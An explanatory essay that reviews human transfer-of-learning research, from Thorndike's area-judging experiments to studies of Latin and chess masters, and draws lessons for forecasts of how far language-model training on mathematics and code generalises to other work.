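# What a century of human transfer-of-learning research suggests about AI generalization forecasts

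## What transfer of learning is and why AI forecasts depend on it

Transfer of learning is the effect that training on one task has on performance or speed of learning in another. Someone who drives a car learns to drive a truck faster than someone who has never driven, and mathematics prepares students for physics. Psychologists have run experiments on transfer since 1901, largely because schools depend on it. Pupils learn from exercise books in classrooms and need to use what they learn elsewhere. Perkins and Salomon (1992) say in their encyclopedia article *Transfer of Learning* that education does not achieve its goals unless transfer occurs, and that transfer very often does not occur.

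AI researchers study much the same thing under the name of generalisation. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the transfer of learning from one context to a new and possibly similar one. Developers train language models heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Any forecast of when such models will handle most office work depends on an assumption about how far that training helps with other tasks.

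### The basic terms

The source task is the one a learner trains on, and the target task is the one on which a researcher measures the effect. In the driving example, the car is the source and the truck is the target. Transfer is positive when the source helps, as when a Spanish speaker picks up Italian quickly. It is negative when the source hurts, as when a driver used to a manual gearbox tries to press a clutch in an automatic car, and zero when the source has no effect. According to Perkins and Salomon, negative transfer mostly causes trouble early on, and learners correct for it with practice.

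Near transfer occurs between tasks that closely resemble each other, as when a mechanic repairs a new engine built much like the old ones. Far transfer occurs between tasks with little resemblance, and the stock example is a chess player who applies "take control of the center" to politics. The difference is a matter of degree, and some cases are hard to place even roughly. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves rings between pegs under fixed rules. Psychologists have rewritten it as a story about monsters passing globes to one another, with exactly the same logic. Most people who have worked on one version don't see the connection to the other, but they use it well once somebody points it out. The two versions look very different despite their shared logic, and Perkins and Salomon leave open whether transfer between them is near or far.

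The boundary between transfer and ordinary learning is blurry because every later test differs a little from the lesson. With pupils this is a minor problem, since a teacher knows roughly what the class has covered. But a language model may have read thousands of examples of the target task, in which case its good performance on that task is not evidence of transfer.

### How developers train a language model

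A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights, usually in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment of a very large and varied body of text from the fragments before it, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the real continuation more probable. The text includes statutes, recipes, chemistry papers and computer code, so the model learns something about all of them. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers, such as helpful replies to questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes many attempts at a problem without needing an example answer, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes the better attempts more likely. RL is easiest to run where a program can do the grading, which is one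 reason it is so often used on mathematics and code. An improvement after SFT or RL may be a new ability, or it may be elicitation, meaning that the training has made the model use an ability it already had.

### Nine ways for two tasks to differ

"Far" covers many different distances, and this was the complaint of the psychologists Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* They argued that a century of dispute over far transfer had made little progress because researchers were comparing "apples and oranges". Their taxonomy has nine dimensions. Three concern the content of the transfer:

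- the learned skill, which may be a fixed procedure, a way of representing problems or a general principle;
- the performance change the researcher looks for, such as speed, accuracy or a different approach;
- the memory demands, which are light if the learner only has to carry out a method and heavy if the learner must also recall it and recognise that it fits.

The other six concern context. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, explains them with a student who takes introductory genetics and then, over the winter break, talks with a relative about the chance that the relative's child will have brown eyes. The knowledge domain hardly changes, but the physical context changes from a classroom to a family gathering. The temporal context is fairly near, since the student took the course that same term, while the functional context shifts from coursework to family life. The review counts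 the social context as near because one individual still passes the knowledge on. The modality is far because the student learned by reading and answering exam questions and must now hold a conversation.

Two other cases matter more here. One is the old argument that studying Latin trains the mind and so improves a pupil's geometry. The other is a modern version of the same idea, in which a developer uses RL to train a model on competition mathematics and hopes it will also get better at legal drafting. The placements below are judgements, and several are debatable.

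| Dimension | Latin to geometry | RL on competition mathematics to legal drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Supposedly general: attention, orderly reasoning | Unknown: careful reasoning in general, or tricks for contest problems |
| Performance change | More accurate proofs, or quicker progress in the course | Better drafts in a lawyer's judgement |
| Memory demands | Heavy: a geometry lesson contains no reminder of Latin | Heavy: a request for a lease contains no reminder of mathematics |
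| Knowledge domain | Far | Far |
| Physical context | Near: the same school | No clear counterpart; perhaps the software and tools around the model |
| Temporal context | Months or years | Weights do not fade with time, but later training can overwrite them |
| Functional context | Near: both are schoolwork | Far: a contest problem against paid work for a client |
| Social context | Near: the pupil works alone | Farther: a lease has to suit at least two parties |
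| Modality | Fairly near: written work, plus diagrams | Both text, but a short answer against a long document |

Transfer from Latin to geometry is plainly far on only one of the six context dimensions. The poor results for Latin reported by Edward Thorndike, the psychologist who began this line of research, therefore look worse than the label "far transfer" suggests. Transfer from mathematics to law is far on more dimensions, so on that count a forecaster should expect less of it. But two of the rows barely apply to a machine, and nobody can fill in the row that probably matters most, the learned skill, by reasoning alone.

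According to *Brief Strategy Training in Aging*, a study of memory training, Barnett and Ceci thought transfer was most likely when the learner moves from a deep general principle to a specific task, the two tasks make similar demands, and the new task requires little recall. RL on mathematics could meet the first condition if it instils something general, but it seems to do badly on the second. Barnett and Ceci also concluded that a single effect size for far transfer is misguided. They found substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but the critical conditions for many key questions had not been tested. A forecaster who applies one average from the human literature to AI is therefore using a mixture of quite different comparisons.

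### Two measures that can disagree

Researchers measure transfer either as an immediate gain on the target task or as savings, the reduction in the practice needed to learn it. Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a guide written for the US Air Force, gives a formula for each. The setting is a test of whether time in a flight simulator helps student pilots in a real aircraft. One group trains in the simulator first, and a control group goes straight to the aircraft. With *X* for the simulator group's average grade in the aircraft and *C* for the control group's,

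$$\text{immediate gain} = \frac{X - C}{C} \times 100$$

If the simulator group averages 10.50 on a 12-point scale and the control group 8.75, the gain is 20 percent. For savings, *X* and *C* stand for the hours each group needs in the aircraft to reach a set standard, and the subtraction runs the other way:

$$\text{savings} = \frac{C - X}{C} \times 100$$

A control group that needs 10 hours and a simulator group that needs 5 give savings of 50 percent.

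Neither formula counts the time spent on the source training. Payne adds the transfer effectiveness ratio, which divides the flying hours saved by the hours spent in the simulator. If five hours in the simulator save five hours in the aircraft, the ratio is 1.0. If the simulator course took 20 hours instead, the savings would still be 50 percent, but the ratio would fall to 0.25. If simulator time also cost as much as flying, it would be cheaper to train the students only in the aircraft. An AI developer faces the same choice between training a model on more mathematics, in the hope that the gains transfer to legal work, and training it directly on legal work.

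Both measures have versions for language models. *Donors and Recipients* (2025), which fine-tunes models on one task in one language and tests them on others, reports immediate gain as a change in percentage points, so that a model going from 62 to 65 percent correct has gained 3. It also counts a "harm rate", the share of targets on which the score falls by a point or more. For savings, *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) used "effective data transferred", the amount of training data that pretraining makes unnecessary. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) writes it as

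$$D_T(\ell) = \mathcal{L}_R^{-1}(\ell) - \mathcal{L}_P^{-1}(\ell)$$

Here ℓ is a target level of loss, a measure of prediction error. The first term is the amount of data a model needs to reach that loss from random weights, and the second is the amount it needs from pretrained weights. If the model needs 10 million fragments of data from random weights and 4 million from pretrained weights, pretraining saves 6 million, or 60 percent. The target task in that work was forecasting time series, which are numbers recorded over time and very different from prose. Models that started from the weights of a small language model still converged earlier than models that started from random weights. The gap was widest in the first 100 training steps, which is good evidence that pretraining speeds up early learning but weaker evidence that it improves the best performance a model can reach.

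Whether researchers find transfer can depend on how they measure it. *Learning and Transfer*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's book *How People Learn*, describes experiments in which students learned several text-editing programs in turn. Transfer to the second editor was much greater on the second day of using it than on the first. The chapter concludes that a single test straight after training often seriously underestimates transfer. Similarly, a model that drafts contracts no better after training on mathematics might still need only half as much legal training afterwards, and a benchmark run right after the mathematics training would not detect this.

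### Effect size and the control group

Studies of people use different tests with different scales, so reviewers convert the results to a common unit. The effect size *g* is the difference between the trained and control groups in standard deviations, the standard deviation being a measure of how widely scores spread from person to person:

$$g = J \times \frac{M_{\text{trained}} - M_{\text{control}}}{SD}$$

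*M* is a group's average score, or its average improvement, and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. At *g* = 0.4, the average trained person does better than about 66 percent of the control group. At *g* = 0.1, the figure is 54 percent, close to the 50 percent expected if training had no effect.

The measured effect of training depends heavily on what the control group does in the meantime. A passive control group only takes the tests before and after, which accounts for practice on the test because both groups take it twice. But the trained group has also spent weeks with attentive staff, expecting to improve, and people who expect to improve may try harder. An active control group does a different but equally engaging activity, so both groups get attention and expect to improve. Suppose 20 people train their memory and gain 6 points on a reasoning test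 whose standard deviation is 10. If 20 passive controls gain 2 points, the effect size *g* is 0.39. If 20 active controls gain 5, it is 0.10. The training is the same in both comparisons, so about three quarters of the effect measured against passive controls comes from something other than the training's content.

Almost any further training may teach a language model to write longer answers or to follow the test's format, and its legal score may rise for that reason alone. This is related to the problem of people trying harder because a researcher has taken an interest in them, which language models presumably do not do. The counterpart of an active control is a copy of the model that gets the same amount of training on something else. Effect sizes are also hard to compare, because *g* depends on the spread among people and results for a model usually come in percentage points. A *g* of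 0.2 in schoolchildren and a 3-point rise in a model therefore cannot go on one scale without further assumptions.

### Three claims about training, and what each does to a date

Forecasts often run together three claims about where broad ability comes from.

One view is that narrow training, on a single domain or a few similar tasks, yields broad capability. A model that gets good enough at mathematics and code would also become good at law, management and biology. A researcher can test this by training a model in one domain and measuring its performance in the others before and after.

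Another claim is that training on many dissimilar tasks, as in pretraining, yields broad capability. This is a much safer claim, partly because little of that capability has to come from transfer. A model that has read a great deal of law and then answers legal questions may just have learned some law.

The remaining claim is that training a model on many narrow tasks, each with its own examples or grader, eventually enables it to do tasks outside the training set. Researchers can test this by holding some tasks back and measuring whether performance on them improves as the number of training tasks grows.

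A released model is poor evidence for telling these apart, because its developer has usually done all three sorts of training. If the model improves at contracts in a year when the developer spent heavily on mathematics training, the cause may be that training, better pretraining text, or a few thousand undisclosed graded contracts. Theory does not settle the question either. Ilievski and colleagues point out that mathematical theories of generalisation deal mainly with learning from a sample and predicting new data of the same sort, and are less developed for moving a model to a new domain.

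A hypothetical example shows how much forecasts depend on transfer. Suppose office work consists of 1,000 kinds of task and developers can build training for 50 of them a year. With no transfer, covering every task takes 20 years. If earlier training halves the training each new task needs, and the work of building it shrinks in proportion, it takes about 10 years. If a model can do the untrained tasks once it has trained on 200, it takes 4. If narrow training on mathematics and code is enough, the number of tasks doesn't matter, and the date depends only on progress in those two fields. If ability comes only from broad training, the limit is how fast developers can collect good records of every sort of work, including the many sorts that people do without writing much down. Two forecasters who agree on computing power, budgets and the pace of progress in mathematics could therefore still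 differ by more than a decade because they make different assumptions about transfer.

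## Laboratory experiments on people

Around 1900, most educators believed in formal discipline, the doctrine that the mind has general faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and that exercising a faculty on any material strengthens it for every other use. Schools defended Latin and geometry on these grounds, and handbooks for teachers described arithmetic as a source of lifelong habits of attention and accuracy. Few people had tested the doctrine, but the psychologist William James had tried it on himself. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he describes learning 158 lines of a Victor Hugo poem at about 50 seconds a line, then spending more than a month memorising *Paradise Lost*. The next 158 lines of Hugo took him about 57 seconds each, although he attributed some of the slowdown to tiredness.

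### Judging areas and marking letters

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, turned this kind of self-test into an experimental method. They tested people on one task, trained them on a closely related one, and repeated the original test. The tasks included memorising, picking out words on a page, and judging lengths, weights and areas.

In the experiment they describe most fully, six people guessed the areas of paper shapes in square centimetres, with three squares of known size in front of them for comparison. The subjects then made one to two thousand practice guesses on rectangles of one shape, checking the true area after each guess. By the end their average error on these rectangles was between 0.4 and 4 square centimetres. Finally they took the first test again, without feedback. The table gives each person's average error after practice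 divided by the error before it, so 0.5 means the error halved and anything above 1 means the person got worse.

| Subject | Rectangles of the practised shape | Triangles, circles and other shapes |
|---|---|---|
| T. | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Be. | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Br. | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| J. W. | 1.11 | 1.75 |
| W. | 0.26 | 1.18 |
| E. B. | 0.42 | 0.75 |

The median error fell by about half on the practised shape and by about a fifth on the others, and two of the six people got worse at the others. This was near transfer, since only the shape of the paper had changed. Thorndike and Woodworth even found differences in accuracy between neighbouring sizes. One subject's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and only 3.1 for an area of 42, and across all their subjects such jumps were too common to be due to chance.

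Thorndike and Woodworth explained the results with the theory of identical elements, in which "spread of practice occurs only where identical elements are concerned". An element could be a habit or an idea, not just a physical movement. Subject Be., who improved most on the new shapes, had noticed a tendency to guess in one direction during practice and had learned to correct for it. That correction works for triangles as well as rectangles, so they counted it as an element common to both tasks.

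In another set of experiments, people practised marking every word that contained certain letters, or every word of a certain type. After one subject spent 90 minutes marking verbs, the time he or she needed fell by 17 percent for verbs and 3 percent for other parts of speech. Eight untrained people took three of the letter tests twice, and their times fell by 5 to 14 percent simply because they had done the tests before. Where accuracy improved on new letter pairs, it improved most on pairs that included a practised letter, as the theory of identical elements predicts.

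The evidence was weak, since the area experiment had six subjects and no control group. Thorndike and Woodworth called their experiments rough and claimed only to show general tendencies. But better studies soon gave similar results. In 1911 W. G. Sleight divided 84 schoolgirls into four matched groups. Three groups spent 12 hours over six weeks memorising poetry, tables or the substance of prose passages, and the fourth did no memory practice. On ten varied memory tests, the trained groups finished on average only 5 to 10 points ahead of the untrained one, while repeating the tests alone raised scores by about 52 points. Without the untrained group, Sleight could easily have concluded that memory drills work very well.

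### Teaching the principle

Charles Judd, a psychologist who disagreed with Thorndike, thought that people transfer general principles. In an experiment he reported in 1908, fifth- and sixth-grade boys threw darts at a target under water. Light bends, or refracts, as it leaves water, so the target is not where it appears to be. Judd's team explained refraction to one group but not to the other. With the target 12 inches down, the two groups did about equally well, because everyone had to learn to throw. When the team reduced the depth to 4 inches, the boys who knew about refraction adjusted quickly, while the others kept making large errors.

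Judd's result became one of the most cited in the field, although he published no scores and did not say how many boys took part. In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder tested the idea again with 90 eighth-grade boys. They used an air gun because their darts kept bouncing off the water. They counted the shots each boy needed before he could hit the target three times in a row, first with the target six inches underwater and then with it two inches underwater.

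| Group | Shots needed at 6 inches | Shots needed at 2 inches |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.10 | 6.03 |
| Explanation of refraction | 8.50 | 5.37 |
| Same, plus a sentence on the effect of depth | 7.73 | 4.63 |

At two inches, the boys with the fullest explanation needed 23 percent fewer shots than the boys with none, an effect size *g* of about 0.58. Hendrickson and Schroeder took this as support for Judd, but it supports only part of his claim. The boys with the fullest explanation had the same 1.4-shot lead at six inches as at two, and all three groups improved by about 3.1 shots between the depths. So the explanation helped at both depths, but there was no sign in the replication that it helped more when the target moved, which was the striking part of Judd's account.

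M. C. Barlow got a larger effect in the 1930s by giving seventh- and eighth-grade pupils two weeks of lessons in analysing and generalising. On a test of interpreting fables, which differed from the lesson material, their average rose from 3.3 correct answers to 5.4, while a control group stayed at about 3.1. When Barlow retested some of the pupils a year later, the controls had caught up, averaging 5.8 correct answers to the trained pupils' 5.7. The lessons had probably just taught the pupils sooner what they would have learned anyway.

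Thorndike could accept all of this, because he counted general principles and ideas about method among his identical elements. On his account, a boy who applies refraction at both depths uses the same element twice. That makes the two theories hard to tell apart, and it weakens the theory of identical elements. If a researcher can name the common element after seeing the result, the theory fits any result. It makes a prediction only if someone lists the elements of both tasks beforehand.

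### An old solution in a new setting

Knowing a principle is of little use to someone who doesn't notice that it applies. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) studied this difference between knowing and noticing with a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor must destroy a patient's stomach tumour with a ray, but a ray strong enough to do this also destroys the healthy tissue in its way, and weaker rays harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong enough only where they meet.

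Gick and Holyoak varied whether students read a story before seeing the puzzle and whether they then got a hint that the story might help. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on the roads will explode under a large force and not under a small one. The general splits the army into small groups that converge on the fortress by different roads.

Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, later tested students who had read two such stories. In one, a fire chief has a circle of people all throw buckets of water at a fire at once. The table combines results from both papers.

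| What the students had before the puzzle | Found the converging rays | Students |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 8% | 50 |
| One story, with a hint | 76% | 47 |
| One story, no hint | 41% | 17 |
| One story among three, with a hint | 92% | 12 |
| One story among three, no hint | 20% | 15 |
| Two stories, compared in writing, no hint | 47% | 19 |
| Two stories, not compared, no hint | 16% | 19 |
| Two stories, compared, no hint, about 30 minutes of another task in between | 11% | 35 |
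| Two stories, compared, no hint, a week later in another room | 7% | 15 |

The groups were small, and the share of people who solved the problem when given one story and no hint varied between experiments. Pedone et al. (2001) report that typically about 10 percent of people solve it with no story and about 30 percent with a story but no hint, and that roughly another 50 percent solve it after a hint.

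The results from the students who had memorised three stories are the most informative. Those with and without the hint remembered the general's story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. The hint was only that one of the stories might help, so the students still had to pick the right story and work out what corresponded to what, and nearly all of them did. Of the 15 who got no hint, 12 said that using the stories had never occurred to them. Their difficulty was noticing that a story was relevant, as it is for people given the two versions of the Tower of Hanoi. A language model that drafts leases no better after mathematics training could also have learned a useful method and failed to apply it, and a researcher could not tell from its score alone whether that had happened.

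Comparing two stories helps people notice that they apply to a new problem. In experiments published in 1983, Gick and Holyoak asked students to write down how two stories were alike. These students solved the puzzle more often than students given a single story, and those who described the likeness well did best. Gick and Holyoak concluded that comparison leads people to form a schema, an abstract description of a type of problem and its solution, such as "when one large force would do damage, send many small ones from different sides". A schema leaves out details such as soldiers and fire buckets, so it is easier to connect with a tumour. Catrambone and Holyoak also found that comparison helped, but in their study the link between the quality of the description and success on the puzzle was too weak to rule out chance (58 percent of students with a suitable description solved it unprompted,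 against 29 percent of the rest). Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparing examples the best-established way to get people to transfer a shared structure.

However, the benefit disappeared after students spent half an hour filling in a questionnaire for another experiment. Those who had compared two stories then solved the puzzle at the same rate as people who had read nothing. Most still remembered the solution, since 71 percent had produced it after a hint. Catrambone and Holyoak did get students to transfer the solution without a hint after a week and in a different setting, but only by using three stories, detailed questions that directed students to the relevant features, and a reworded puzzle that emphasized what it shared with the stories.

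### Seventy-nine digits and six letters

All of these people had practised for hours at most. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon describe how one student, known as S. F., trained for about 230 hours. S. F. heard random digits at one per second and repeated them back in order. The next list was one digit longer after a correct answer and one digit shorter after a mistake. S. F. could repeat seven digits at the start, which is ordinary, and 79 after about 20 months.

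When the researchers switched from digits to letters, S. F.'s span dropped back to about six consonants. S. F., a keen long-distance runner, had learned to interpret groups of digits as race times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Groups that didn't work as times could become ages or dates. S. F. had also learned to store these groups in a fixed order for recall. When the researchers used lists that could not be turned into race times, S. F.'s performance fell sharply.

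Only one person was studied, but the comparison is between two of his own tests, and the difference is very large. Someone who had seen only the digit scores would have credited S. F. with an extraordinary memory. The result fits easily with the theory of identical elements, since encoding digits as race times does not help with remembering consonants. It is much harder to reconcile with the idea that practice strengthens memory as a whole.

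### Counting shared rules

Mark Singley and John Anderson ran the text-editor experiments mentioned in the previous section and collected them with related studies in *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989). They also dealt with the weakness in Thorndike's theory by specifying the elements in advance. In Anderson's theory of skill, a person who can do a task has learned a set of if-then rules, called production rules. For a text editor, one rule might be "if the goal is to delete a word and the cursor is on it, press this key", and another might be "if the marked-up page has more corrections, find the next one". Singley and Anderson wrote out the rules for each editor, counted how many any two editors shared, and used the overlap to predict how much faster people would learn one editor if they already knew the other.

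Their learners were secretarial trainees who could type but had not used a computer editor. Some learned a line editor, in which the user types commands that refer to numbered lines, and then learned another one. Transfer between two line editors was very large. Transfer from line editors to a screen editor, where the user moves a cursor around the text, was moderate, even though the two look different and have few keystrokes in common. Much of the overlap was in more abstract rules for planning a correction. People who had spent the same time typing at a terminal gained little on the screen editor, although typing looks more like screen editing than line editing does.

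A small example shows how the prediction works. Suppose editor A needs 80 rules, editor B needs 100, the two share 60, and every rule takes two minutes to learn. A beginner needs 200 minutes for B. Someone who already knows A has 40 rules left to learn and needs 80 minutes, so

$$\text{savings} = \frac{200 - 80}{200} \times 100 = 60\%$$

In the other direction, the savings are 60 out of 80, or 75 percent, so transfer need not be symmetrical. Learning A takes 160 minutes and saves 120 minutes on B, so the transfer effectiveness ratio is 0.75. Someone who needs only B would therefore spend less time overall by skipping A, despite the large savings.

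This is the most useful of the theories so far to a forecaster, because it expresses similarity as a number before anyone runs the test. That number is hard to get because two analysts might split the same skill into different rules, and most skills are harder to split than text editing. Nobody has a list of the rules for drafting a lease, or for what a language model learns from a million mathematics problems.

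### Detterman's case against transfer

Douglas Detterman, an intelligence researcher, reviewed much of this literature in *The Case for the Prosecution* (1993) and concluded that Thorndike was right. Detterman thought transfer was rare and became less likely as situations grew less similar. Most experiments fail to find it. He argued that many of those claiming success told subjects to use what they had just learned or made the connection obvious, which he regarded as following instructions rather than transfer. He advised teachers to teach people what they need to know instead of teaching something else and hoping it transfers.

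Experiments with a delay between the stories and the puzzle weaken the case for unprompted transfer. In the early analogy experiments, students read the stories and tried the puzzle in one sitting, and may well have guessed that the two were related. When Catrambone and Holyoak put another task in between, unprompted transfer disappeared. Rand Spencer and Robert Weisberg had found much the same in 1986. Their students read the stories for an experimenter, and an instructor later presented the puzzle as a class demonstration. Hardly any of the students used the stories to solve it.

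Whether transfer after a hint should count depends on the question. Detterman has a strong case if the question is what people do when left alone, and the unprompted rates are then the right ones to look at. But if the question is whether training has given people something they can use elsewhere, a vague hint that raises success from 20 to 92 percent is strong evidence that it has. Giving a language model a hint may also take little effort, since a developer can attach a standing instruction to every request. But somebody has to know which earlier lesson is relevant, and perhaps nobody does when the task is really new.

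Detterman's argument is also weaker against Singley and Anderson's results. Their trainees learned a second text editor much faster without needing to spot a hidden analogy. He could fairly answer that two text editors are similar, and that he expects transfer between similar tasks. The dispute is therefore mostly about far transfer, and none of these experiments offers a strong example of people achieving it unprompted and after a delay.

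### Testing how fast people learn next

John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz replied to this pessimism in *Rethinking Transfer* (1999). They objected to the test most researchers use, which they called sequestered problem solving because the subject works alone and, like a sequestered jury, has no access to outside information. Outside the laboratory, people look things up, ask questions and try again. Bransford and Schwartz proposed measuring preparation for future learning, or how well earlier experience helps someone learn when new information is available.

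In one example, fifth-graders and college students had to draw up a plan for protecting bald eagles. Both groups wrote poor plans, so on a conventional test the college students' extra schooling had transferred very little. The researchers then asked each group what they would want to find out. The children asked about individual birds, such as what eagles eat. The college students asked about ecosystems and which specialists a recovery programme would need, which would probably have led them to a better plan.

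This example doesn't measure learning, but an experiment Schwartz and Bransford published the year before does. Some students looked for patterns in data from classic memory experiments, while others summarised a text on the same material. Both groups then heard a lecture. When they later predicted the results of a new experiment, the students who had worked with the data did much better. Another group, which worked with the data twice but heard no lecture, did poorly. So working with the data had little value by itself but made the lecture far more useful, and a test given before the lecture would not have shown this.

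The text-editor example shows how much the two kinds of test can differ. A person who knows 60 of editor B's 100 rules will save 60 percent of the learning time. But suppose correcting a page takes ten rules, picked at random, and one missing rule spoils the page. The chance of getting the first page right is then about 0.6 to the tenth power, or 0.6 percent. An immediate test would therefore show almost no transfer, even though the person already knows more than half the rules.

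Thorndike and Woodworth acknowledged this problem in 1901, writing that they had tested ability and not the ability to improve, and that training might raise the ability to improve without changing ability itself. The objection therefore applies to their own results, and to every null result from a single test straight after training. It does not make those results positive, because nobody knows whether the people who practised on rectangles would have learned to judge triangles faster.

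Short experiments are good at finding causes because researchers can assign people at random and change one thing, such as a hint or a written comparison. Such experiments showed that remembering a solution and noticing that it applies are separate steps. But the share of people who solve the puzzles is a poor guide to how often people transfer learning in ordinary life, because the experimenters chose the puzzles, and a more obvious analogy or a reworded question would have changed that share.

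The training was also short and narrow. Apart from S. F., who practised a single task, these people spent between a few minutes and a few weeks on the source task. Few saw more than three examples of a principle, whereas a language model may train on thousands. An hour of marking verbs is weak evidence about the effects of studying Latin for several years. To learn about those effects, researchers have to study pupils in schools, as Thorndike did in the 1920s when he compared the test gains of thousands of high-school pupils who had taken different subjects.

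## Studies of Latin, chess masters and schooling

Researchers usually study the effects of years of training by comparing people who have had it with people who have not. The main difficulty is selection, meaning that the two groups may have differed before the training began. For example, Giovanni Sala and colleagues (2017) pooled studies that had given tests of intelligence and related abilities to chess players and non-players, and found that the players scored about half a standard deviation higher. Chess may have made them more intelligent, or intelligent people may be more likely to take up chess and stick with it.

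Selection alone can produce what looks like transfer. Suppose chess does nothing for mathematics, players start half a standard deviation ahead in intelligence, and intelligence correlates at 0.6 with mathematics marks. The players will then be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 standard deviations ahead in mathematics, and the average player will outscore about 62 percent of non-players. Advocates of Latin often rely on comparisons of this sort. MODG's *Why Latin*, a school's case for the subject, cites figures from 1980 for pupils who took a Latin test alongside the SAT, the American college entrance test. They scored 144 points above the national average on the verbal part and 122 above on the mathematics part. MODG takes this as evidence that Latin helps in every subject. But if abler pupils had chosen Latin, we would also see a lead in mathematics nearly as large as the verbal one. Correlations between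 released language models' scores on different benchmarks raise a similar problem.

Researchers can reduce the problem by testing people before and after the training, or by comparing groups that started out equal. Sometimes they can use a law or an age rule that gave some people more training than others regardless of ability.

### Latin and other school subjects

In *Mental Discipline in High School Studies* (1924), Thorndike reported on more than 8,000 pupils who took two intelligence tests a year apart. He compared the gains of pupils who had taken different subjects to estimate how much each subject had contributed. A second study in 1925–26 added about 5,000 pupils. The table gives the estimates in test points, relative to a common baseline.

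| Subjects | 1922–23 | 1925–26 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, geometry, trigonometry | +2.33 | +3.64 | +2.99 |
| Civics, economics, psychology, sociology | +0.27 | +5.50 | +2.89 |
| Chemistry, physics, general science | +2.64 | +2.77 | +2.71 |
| Arithmetic and bookkeeping | +2.92 | +2.28 | +2.60 |
| Physical training | +0.66 | +1.00 | +0.83 |
| Latin and French | +1.64 | −0.07 | +0.79 |
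| Cooking, sewing, stenography | −0.47 | +0.19 | −0.14 |
| Biology, botany, agriculture and related subjects | −0.90 | +0.60 | −0.15 |
| Dramatic art | −0.29 | −0.67 | −0.48 |

Mathematics ranked highest on average, but bookkeeping was close behind, and Latin and French did no better than physical training. The estimates were also unstable. The estimate for civics and the social sciences rose from 0.27 to 5.50 between the two studies, which suggests that much of the ranking is noise.

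Pupils' initial ability mattered far more than their choice of subjects. In the 1922–23 results, those who started with the most ability gained the most, whatever they studied. Thorndike suggested that a psychologist from Mars who had never heard of mental discipline might well dismiss the choice of subjects as unimportant, and would be sure of only one cause of the gains, the intellect the pupils already had.

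This pattern can distort before-and-after tests. If abler pupils improve faster, a subject that attracts them will appear to produce larger gains even if it contributes nothing. Thorndike thought this explained the reputation of the classics. Latin and Greek had seemed to make good thinkers because good thinkers studied them, and by the 1920s physics and trigonometry seemed to do so for the same reason. He tried to allow for initial ability. If he did so imperfectly, the error probably favoured the academic subjects, which makes their small lead even less impressive. *Big Chief's GG*, a profile of Thorndike in *Time*, credits his findings with hastening the removal of Latin and Greek from schools.

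Researchers found larger effects when they tested skills closer to the school subject than those measured by an intelligence test. In 1916 Hewins divided 84 high-school botany pupils into two equivalent groups and gave one of them practice in observing and recording plants. Compared with the other group, the practised pupils gained about 34 percent on biological observation tests and about 5 percent on non-biological ones. In a 1914 comparison, pupils whose Latin teacher stressed the origins of English words averaged 61 percent on tests of English spelling and vocabulary, against 32 percent for pupils taking a modern language. The researcher had no scores from before the course, so some of that gap may reflect which pupils took Latin. But some benefit is plausible, because the test words included "benevolence" and "competition", which come from Latin.

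Later research in Germany took more care to compare pupils who started out alike. Ludwig Haag and Elsbeth Stern followed 208 pupils at academic secondary schools in and around Nuremberg, 115 of whom began with Latin as their first foreign language and 93 with English. The groups started with similar IQs and similar marks in German and mathematics. After two years, they still did not differ in IQ or mathematics. After four years, pupils with four, two or no years of Latin did equally well on reasoning and on understanding texts. Those with four years were better at spotting grammatical mistakes in German and at combining short German sentences into complex ones. The theory of identical elements predicts gains on these tasks because translating Latin involves a great deal of grammar.

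By the same theory, Latin should help with Spanish, which descends from it. Haag and Stern (2003), in *In Search of the Benefits of Learning Latin*, tested 50 German women who had just finished a beginners' Spanish course at university. All had learned English at school, and then half had studied Latin and half French, for an average of between five and six years. The two groups were similar in verbal intelligence, interest in Spanish and time spent on homework. The women translated a 150-word German text into Spanish, and a teacher who did not know which language each had studied at school sorted the errors.

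The Latin group made 5.88 grammar errors on average and the French group 4.04, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. The Latin group also made more vocabulary errors, but that gap was small enough to be chance. In Latin, a noun's ending shows its role in the sentence, while Spanish and French rely on prepositions and word order. Women who had learned Latin sometimes left out prepositions, writing the equivalent of "a litre milk", and none of the French group did this in the kinds of phrase that Haag and Stern counted. The Latin group also dropped auxiliary verbs and invented verb forms such as *erant*, which is correct in Latin but not in Spanish. These three kinds of error averaged 2.24 per person in the Latin group and 0.24 in the French group. That difference of 2.0 is larger than the whole gap in grammar errors, so the Latin group made slightly fewer of the other grammar errors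 overall.

Negative transfer from Latin grammar is the more likely cause of this. Selection explains it poorly, because weaker students would make more errors of every kind. But the study had no group without a second foreign language, so Latin may still have been better preparation for Spanish than nothing.

### Chess masters' memory

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon compared a chess master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players placed only a few correctly.

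The random boards help to rule out selection. If masters were people with exceptional memories, they should remember random boards better too. Chase and Simon concluded that the master saw familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remembered each group as a single item, much as S. F. remembered four digits as one race time. In 1978, the psychologist Michelene Chi similarly reported that children who played chess well remembered chess positions better than adults who knew less about the game, but that the adults remembered more digits.

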